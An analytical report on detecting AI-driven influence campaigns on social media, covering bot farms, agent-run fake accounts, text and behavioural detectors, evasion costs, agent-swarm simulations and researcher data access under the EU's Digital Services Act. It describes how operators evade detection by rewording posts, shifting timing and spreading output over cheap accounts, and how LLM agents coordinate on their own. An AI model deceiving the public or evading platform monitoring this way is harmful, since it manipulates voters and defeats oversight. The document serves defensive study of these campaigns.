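In August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American data centres and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing.

Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The search found 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts. None of the accounts had received any engagement, while X's announcement about them had 3.2 million views. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

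These accounts posted little partly because X suspended them. An account that X suspends after three posts might have gone on to post three times a week or 300 times a day, so the case is weak evidence of how the operator meant to use the accounts. The sample is also tiny, at 59 accounts, or 0.03% of the reported farm.

The campaign's use of AI is clearer. Some posts included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich while families opened their electricity bills. Linvill connected the accounts to an operation that OpenAI had reported in June. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and usually asked for English text. Neither news report explains how X found the farm.

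### Accounts run by AI agents

A *New York Times* investigation from September 2026, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes campaigns whose operators used AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. Officials and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

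The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and attacked the Republican Party. Meta removed the network from Facebook and Instagram, according to OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, but that total doesn't show whether each account had a small audience. A hundred accounts would average about 800 followers each, and a thousand about 80. Tagging well-known people also gave the accounts a chance to reach those people's followers, as in the reply attacks described earlier.

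More is known about IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official told the *Times* that its AI agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, as saying that IntelEye was doing defensive research on misuse of the Chinese model DeepSeek. He said that the company bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' attempts to boost engagement were not very successful.

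If Sellek is right, IntelEye's accounts were a test, not an influence campaign. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but an operator might also do it to inflame an argument or learn which messages get a response. Posting rates would not show whether the accounts were a test or a campaign, because they could behave the same way in either case.

### Fake journalists with other people's readers

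The Iranian operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" is the hardest case for the detection proposal. Its operators used ChatGPT to support seven fake Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

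That is about 14 articles per persona, whereas the invented account makes 300 reposts in a day. If the outlets' readers count as the personas' audience, the personas resemble the novelist in the first section's table, who has many followers and rarely posts. If only the personas' own followers count, they may belong with the ordinary users who have few followers and seldom post. The method searches a different cell of the table, the one for accounts that post often to few followers.

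The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appear to have drawn little attention. A search for accounts with few followers that post often could at best have found the accounts that posted those comments, not the articles.

The Russian operation in the same OpenAI report is even harder to detect from its text. Its operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents, among other things, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But the staff wrote much of what the centre published, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would have correctly classified most of the centre's research as human-written.

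### What AI makes cheaper

AI has made convincing personas much cheaper to create. *AI-driven disinformation* describes a Russian network of nearly 1,000 fake accounts that US authorities exposed in July 2024. A program called Meliorator helped give the accounts realistic faces, plausible names and backstories that included political views and local ties. Linvill and Warren judged that their 686-account network was probably inexpensive to run compared with the troll farms of 2016 and 2020, which had to pay people to write.

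AI also lets an operator write a thousand different replies, each about the post it answers, instead of pasting the same slogan under a thousand posts, so a search for copied text finds less. AI-run accounts can also hold conversations, although the network that Linvill and Warren studied never tried to. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the *Times* that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user".

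Accounts and attention remain harder to get. IntelEye got one working account for every ten it bought. If accounts cost 8 cents each, the lowest price in Min's report on fake accounts, each working one would cost only 80 cents, but it would come without an audience.

An operator who can produce text almost for free might post more from each account, open more accounts or write better posts. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X halved their post volume between 2024 and 2026, while the number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. It concludes that operators were probably using AI to improve the quality of their posts. If that is right, AI is moving these campaigns away from the high posting rates that the detection method looks for.

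However, the company could count only the accounts it had identified. The farm that X reported was at least 18 times as large as the company's highest count of active Chinese accounts. Either the company's method missed many accounts, or most accounts in the farm were inactive or used for something other than propaganda.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal who wrote a post

Suppose twenty employees write 200 replies a day and publish them from 100 accounts. Their employer then replaces them with a language model but keeps the same accounts, schedule and targets. A detector that uses only behavioural data (times, accounts and actions) receives the same input before and after the change, so it must give the same answer.

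Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) built a detector of this kind in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*. It identifies state-sponsored trolls from the sequence of their sharing actions and the feedback they get from other users, and ignores the text. Because it ignores the text, switching to AI-written posts doesn't by itself hide the accounts, but it also can't show whether a campaign is AI-generated.

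Operators of influence campaigns may change the timing of their posts when they switch to AI, which could provide a clue. Nobody could type a 60-word reply within two seconds of a post, but a program could paste one that a person wrote a week earlier. AI-written text also appears at an ordinary pace when someone copies it from ChatGPT into X by hand.

Some uses of AI leave no sign in an account's behaviour or text. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Human staff could then follow an AI-written plan but write the posts themselves.

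### Detecting AI-written text

Readers are not very good at identifying AI-written political posts. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people compared real and AI-generated posts about the 2024 US presidential debate. They correctly identified the AI-generated posts in 58.6% of comparisons, when guessing would give about 50%. They did better with TikTok posts than with X posts, and they tended to think that negative messages came from people, which would help an operator who specialises in angry replies.

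Detection software has also performed poorly outside the laboratory. Yang and Menczer tested the leading AI-text detectors of 2023 on the fox8 network, and the detectors could not effectively separate its accounts from human ones. The researchers could instead identify the network by its coordination.

Better detectors would still flag many genuine users, because so many now write with AI. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection, scanned 43 million social media posts. In *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), the company reports that more than 18% of the posts scanned since mid-July appeared to be AI-generated, as did 42% of those on LinkedIn. These figures depend on the accuracy of the company's own detector and on which posts its users scanned.

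Even a detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would have low precision if it treated that text as a sign of a campaign. In the earlier example, a platform has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to a campaign. If 18% of all accounts posted AI-written text, including every campaign account, the detector would flag 1.8 million accounts, and only 0.6% of them would belong to the campaign.

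### Combining text with time, users and topics

A more promising approach is to look for unusual concentrations of AI-written posts. AI can give every post in a campaign different wording, which defeats methods that group similar messages. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues found that even weak text classifiers could reveal such a campaign if it spread a lot of AI-written content at once.

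Grimme (2026) developed the idea further in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*. The study inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of social media posts and compared several ways of detecting them. RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train to sort text into categories, performed best. Grimme then combined its classifications of single messages across periods, users and topics to look for small AI-driven campaigns.

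An invented example shows why combining judgements helps. Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI-written posts and 10% of human-written ones. In one hour, a topic attracts 200 posts from people and 50 from a campaign that uses AI.

- If people had written all 250 posts, the detector would flag about 25, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 5.
- With the campaign, it flags about 55, of which 35 come from the campaign and 20 from people.

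The surge is far too large to be due to chance, even though more than a third of the flags are wrong. An analyst would know that something unusual was happening to that topic in that hour, but would need other evidence, such as which accounts keep appearing in such surges, to identify who was responsible.

Ordinary use of AI makes the surge harder to see. If 18% of the 200 genuine posts were also AI-written, the detector would flag about 77 posts in total, compared with about 52 in an hour with 250 genuine posts. The difference is still nearly four times the usual chance variation. But the calculation assumes genuine users use AI at a steady rate, and a breaking story could prompt many of them to ask a chatbot for a post at the same time.

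Grimme's method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, it detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

The artificial campaigns are the stronger test because Grimme knew which messages GPT had written, and nobody has an equivalent list for the election data. AI-written posts would also increase if ordinary people were adopting chatbots, so the coordinated activity is more informative than the increase. But a party's volunteers could produce the same pattern by openly using AI to write posts after a debate. A detector trained on GPT's writing could also do worse on text from other models. The network that Linvill and Warren studied switched from OpenAI's technology to Dolphin, and IntelEye used DeepSeek.

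### The campaigns that nobody has found

Many of the known cases came to light because somebody made a mistake. Of the 9,112 accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, 7,972 were outside fox8. The other 1,140 were all the known fox8 accounts, so every one of them had made the same slip. If the operator ran other accounts that never posted a refusal, they are missing from the data.

Linvill and Warren learned much of what they know from leaked instructions. One account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. Others posted odd remarks about saving kittens, which matched a published prompt for Dolphin that threatened to kill a kitten whenever the model refused a request. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) likewise uses leaked instructions and repeated text to reconstruct how an AI-driven campaign produced its material. A simple filter could have removed many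 of these clues before the posts went online.

Researchers have detected other networks by their accounts' habits. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) examines a network that promoted regime change in Iran. The investigation began with 37 X accounts. Linvill's team had noticed them because they posted at the same hours, used X's website instead of its more popular mobile apps, and had stolen profile pictures that hid the face. Operators who varied those details would have been harder to spot. The agent campaigns in the *Times* investigation were also crude, according to the people who described them.

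This selection makes it impossible to estimate from known cases how many AI-run campaigns use small accounts that post often. Platforms may catch the busiest accounts before researchers can study them, which would make the pattern look rarer than it is. But it could also look more common than it is, because quiet campaigns are harder to notice. A search for high posting rates would miss some of the known AI-run campaigns, including two networks with hundreds of accounts each.

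A better estimate would need campaigns that several organisations had found independently. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging and releasing some, then checking how many of a second catch have tags. If OpenAI and X had each found ten campaigns and five were the same, the same method would give an estimate of about 20 in all. The data-centre campaign may be one such overlap, since X apparently suspended the accounts in January and OpenAI reported the operation in June. But one overlap is too few for an estimate. OpenAI also cannot see the activity of operators who run downloaded models on their own computers, as the operators of the agent campaigns could.

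## How detection holds up when operators change their behaviour

The detection proposal's fifth premise is that operators cannot cheaply stop using small accounts that post often. Some operators never relied on such accounts, since accounts in the best-measured AI-run networks posted only once or twice a day. For operators who do rely on frequent posting, the cost of changing depends mainly on the price of accounts.

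### The price of posting less

An operator who wants 100,000 posts a day can get them from 1,000 accounts that each post 100 times. If a platform starts flagging accounts that post more than ten times a day, the operator can keep the same output by adding 9,000 accounts and having all 10,000 post ten times each. The rule therefore raises the operator's costs by the cost of the added accounts.

According to the University of Cambridge index, verifying a fake account on X cost an average of 10 cents in the year to July 2025. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, the average across platforms was $4.93. The table applies both prices to different cut-offs.

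| Most posts a day per account | Accounts needed | Extra accounts | Cost at $0.10 | Cost at $4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | – | – | – |
| 50 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $100 | $4,930 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | $900 | $44,370 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 49,000 | $4,900 | $241,570 |

Even a limit of two posts a day would cost the operator less than $5,000, at 10 cents an account. Judging by Pew's figures, that limit would also catch about one in eight genuine American users.

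Operators can usually avoid paying the Japanese price for accounts, because they can register a Facebook account in one country and use it to post about another country's election. WhatsApp and Telegram make this harder by showing users' phone numbers. An account costs about $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, and in the month before national elections those prices rose by an average of 15% and 12%, respectively. The Cambridge team found no link between elections and account prices on Facebook or Instagram.

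The price of a verification is only part of what an operator spends. When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the worse seller charged 10 cents for every attempt, 9,000 working accounts would cost about $4,300, compared with $900 if every attempt worked. Running those accounts for two minutes a day each would also take 300 hours of work a day, or $1,500 at $5 an hour. For an operator who employs people, that daily wage bill is a much bigger deterrent than a single payment of $900. AI agents can do most of this work, so the fifth premise was probably closer to the truth when people ran the accounts by hand.

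### Rules that operators know about

A published cut-off becomes less useful because operators adjust to it and most genuine users don't. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million accounts, a rule flagged 6,000 accounts correctly and 99,900 wrongly. Suppose the platform publishes the rule, and nine in ten of the campaign accounts it would have caught start to post less often. The rule now flags 600 accounts correctly and the same 99,900 wrongly, so its precision falls from 5.7% to 0.6%.

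Keeping the cut-off secret helps only for a while, because an operator can see which accounts survive. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, since suspended users can't dispute a rule they haven't been told. A platform could wait and suspend accounts in batches, which would make it harder for an operator to work out what gave them away, but the campaign would keep running in the meantime.

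A rule can still be useful even if every operator obeys it. Under a limit of ten posts per account per day, an operator who has 1,000 accounts and can't get more would drop from 100,000 posts a day to 10,000, and would need ten days to publish what used to take one. In a fast-moving crisis, that delay could matter more than the financial cost.

Schroeder and colleagues expect a continuing arms race, and want technical defences in general to make campaigns more complicated, more expensive and more likely to be discovered. In BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder describes the goal as making manipulation too expensive to be profitable. That could work against firms that sell fake engagement, but a government trying to influence a foreign election doesn't need to make a profit, so $900 won't deter it.

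A cut-off can also backfire, because an operator who replaces 1,000 busy accounts with 10,000 quiet ones may end up with a campaign that looks more like public opinion. The cut-off is more useful if the platform also makes accounts hard to obtain.

### Signals by how much they cost to change

Posting rate is one of several signals that a detector can use, and most of the others cost more to change.

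| Signal | Cost to change | What the operator gives up | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Very low | Almost nothing, if AI writes the posts | Anyone |
| Posting rate | Low | Some output, or the price of more accounts | Anyone |
| Timing | Usually low | The effect of acting all at once | Anyone |
| Shared targets | Moderate | Combined support for one message | Mostly public |
| Account history | High for new accounts | Months or years of preparation | Partly public |
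| Technical infrastructure | Moderate to high | Money for phones, SIM cards and connections | Mainly the platform |
| Followers who are real people | High | The work of winning their attention | Partly public, but hard to verify |

The evidence is strongest for changes in wording and timing. In the part of *TeleTwin* that used real Telegram data, a language model wrote the posts for invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels. Each channel published ten ordinary messages a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's message.

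A detector that looked for identical text found the copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but when the model reworded each post, the detector did no better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.36 and 0.53. The AUC of a detector that looked for close timing fell from at least 0.95 to between 0.42 and 0.54 when the channels no longer posted at nearly the same time. The campaigns could make either change without posting less.

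Readers are unlikely to notice the rewording. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people correctly identified AI text only 50% to 52% of the time.

Operators find it hard to change their timing when a tactic depends on it, as the Turkish attacks on Twitter's trending list did. The repeated reposting on X, where the gaps drifted from minutes towards a day, probably didn't need speed.

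Shared targets are harder for operators to give up, because accounts that never support the same message can't have much combined effect. *TeleTwin* also tested a detector that compares the meaning of posts, including posts in different languages. It found every campaign that pushed its message four times a day per channel, with an AUC of 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. For campaigns that made vague claims once a day, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, one campaign channel or none.

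Those quiet campaigns published a quarter as many campaign messages as the loud ones. This is the best example of a detector that could be worth running even if operators know about it, because hiding from it means publishing less. An operator could make up the loss with four times as many channels, but the quiet campaigns had only ten channels each, so the test doesn't show whether 40 would stay hidden.

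Lowering the detector's threshold enough to find 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign would also have flagged 16.6% of the genuine channels. It would have wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 30% of those the researchers called alternative geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that repeated the same news sources as each other were most at risk. A platform that tuned its detector this way could unintentionally suppress one side of an argument.

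An operator can't backdate a new account, but they can buy or steal an old one. The Cambridge index tracks the price of verifying new accounts, so it doesn't show what a five-year-old account with a plausible past would cost. *TeleTwin* recommends using account history and changes in network position over time, but could not test this because all its campaign channels were new.

Technical infrastructure covers the phones, SIM cards, internet connections and software behind the accounts. Many platforms now block cheap virtual phone numbers, so a reliable seller needs physical SIM cards and large banks of phones. High prices in Japan and Australia suggest that rules on SIM cards can raise an operator's costs. The Cambridge team thinks such prices probably reduce abuse, but didn't measure whether they do.

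Some technical clues are easy to disguise. Pote and colleagues found apps whose names imitated official Twitter software, and one that copied the name of another company's app but replaced an O with an identical-looking Greek letter. Operators can rename an app for free, but to move thousands of accounts to separate phones and connections, they have to pay for each account.

Real followers are probably the hardest signal to fake, because people have to decide to follow an account. A follower count is much easier to inflate. An earlier study cited by the Cambridge team found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. But to use real followers as a signal, a platform first has to know which followers are real, and that is much the same problem as finding the campaign.

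### Agents that coordinate without a script

AI agents might not share targets if each worked out its own way to pursue a goal. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested what such agents do on a simulated platform resembling X. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Another 40 agents, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users, played ordinary users, and half of these agents sympathised with the campaign. All 50 ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

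The researchers varied how much the campaign agents knew:

- In the first setting, they knew only the goal.
- In the second, they also knew who their teammates were.
- In the third, they also met privately every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which another agent combined into a shared strategy.

Each setting had three runs of 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group planning | Ordinary agents |
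|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reposts that boosted a teammate | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of their own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Agents that only knew who their teammates were boosted each other about as often as agents that planned regularly. One agent explained that reposting a teammate's message would amplify it and "show solidarity". Operators may therefore not need to send detailed orders, and investigators who look for them might find none.

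The results are more encouraging for detectors that look for shared behaviour. Even the agents that knew only the goal were more than twice as similar to one another in what they reposted as the ordinary agents were. But nobody had asked them to look independent, so the experiment doesn't show how similar they would have been if they had tried.

The claim that this coordination arose without instructions also needs qualifying. The study's main text states that the agents received no coordination guidelines, but its appendix describes the prompt for agents who knew their teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The first setting is a cleaner test, but all ten agents in it were still promoting the same candidate with the same hashtag, which is bound to make their posts alike. It would have been useful to compare them with ten genuine volunteers for one candidate.

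Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that 50 agents, one model and three runs per setting are a small basis for general conclusions. Their significance tests compare pairs of agents, and each agent belongs to nine pairs, so the tests may make small differences look more certain than they are. Simulated users can also be unrealistically alike. In *TeleTwin*'s simulation of Telegram, posts from ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity than posts from the real channels, and every detector failed. If genuine users let AI write more of their posts, those posts could also become somewhat more alike, making detection harder on real platforms.

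In each of two runs of the same simulation, 15 ordinary channels restated a campaign's claims in their own posts, and the detector flagged 11 of the 15. It also flagged slightly more than half of all ordinary channels, so this is weak evidence that being persuaded makes a channel more likely to be flagged. But a detector that compares only what channels write has no obvious way to distinguish a campaign's members from people who believed its claims.

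### The argument about AI swarms

The strongest case against the fifth premise is the article on malicious AI swarms by Schroeder and colleagues, which *Science* published in January 2026. The swarms they describe are groups of largely autonomous AI agents that pursue a shared goal, vary their language and can work across platforms. Such agents could avoid older detectors by posting at different rhythms and using each community's slang. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked.

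Schroeder and colleagues infer what could happen from separate advances in AI, and their article contains no experiment with a swarm. They call their predicted harms "conditional claims" and say that much depends on how platforms are designed and what they reward. They also cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They treat this as an example of the limits that AI could remove. AI could have produced more posts, but those posts wouldn't necessarily have reached more users.

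An agent also needs many views to learn which messages work. To detect a rise in the response rate from 1% to 1.2%, it needs about 43,000 views of each version of a message by the usual statistical standards. The reply network that Linvill and Warren studied got perhaps 5.2 million views in eight months, which is enough for about 60 such tests, or more than 1,000 if each new version doubled the response rate. A network of that size could therefore learn to avoid its worst messages but would struggle to make small improvements to its best ones. The "millions of micro-A/B tests" that the article suggests would require far more views than any campaign described so far has received.

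Schroeder's *IO Factory*, a later simulation by some of the same researchers, ran campaigns among up to 100,000 simulated agents and compared their beliefs with those in matched runs without a campaign. It showed that software can manage a campaign from planning to evaluation. It doesn't settle how much swarms could persuade people, because the changes in belief follow rules that the researchers set. The researchers say these changes don't estimate real-world persuasion.

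Even a perfectly disguised swarm would have to keep promoting its cause and run on some infrastructure. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to monitor continuously for unlikely coordination and let outsiders audit the results. They also suggest small subscription fees. At $1 a month each, 10,000 accounts would cost an operator $10,000 a month, much more than the $900 for slowing down. But genuine users would also have to pay, and some would leave.

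Another proposal is to verify that a human controls each account. This would raise costs, but millions of people lack identity documents, operators can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026) also describes a proposed AI Influence Observatory, where researchers and other organisations would share evidence. Its value would depend on the data they could get.

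### Who can see the expensive signals

Outside researchers mostly see signals that operators can change with little effort, such as public posts, posting times and follower counts. The platform also holds login records, internet addresses, device details and phone numbers. If 10,000 quiet accounts with different writing styles all logged in from one bank of phones, the platform might connect them easily, while a researcher could see nothing unusual.

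Platforms don't always have a strong reason to look for fake accounts, which Schroeder and colleagues point out can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. When a platform does announce that it has found a campaign, outsiders often can't check the evidence, as with the bot farm that X reported in August 2026.

Researchers could once collect large amounts of Twitter data through its API, an interface that lets programs request data. Pote and colleagues describe access to X's API as "extremely expensive". Researchers studying the European Union can also seek data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the European Commission (2025), paragraph 12 covers data that is already public on very large platforms and search engines, while paragraph 4 lets approved researchers apply for non-public data. Both apply only to research on systemic risks in the EU, which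 include threats to elections.

A service is "very large" if at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use it each month. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Access to public data has improved, at least formally. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the European Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas, and had blocked researchers from collecting public data themselves. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

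Tech Policy Press reports that X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions and terms that don't forbid them to scrape public data. X has six months to carry out the plan, until about mid-January 2027. A board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate" before the Commission accepted it. Even if X keeps every promise, researchers won't be able to tell from public data which accounts share a phone.

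Non-public data could reveal that, but researchers were still waiting for it in the autumn of 2026. National regulators had received 49 applications for access by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that they had approved none by 16 September, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

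In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a research team describes its rejected request for TikTok data. The team waited about 80 working days for an answer from the Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms. The request failed five of seven criteria, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests and justification for the data and time periods it wanted.

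Researchers also have to request data without knowing exactly what a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes these as superficial so far. A team that wants to follow a campaign across several platforms must apply separately for each one.

A wait of 80 working days is about 16 weeks, longer than many election campaigns, so the process is poorly suited to catching an influence campaign while it is active. It could be more useful for testing detectors afterwards. With login and device records for a random sample of accounts, researchers could check how many of the accounts that post often but have few followers share an operator, and how many belong to people who simply post a lot.
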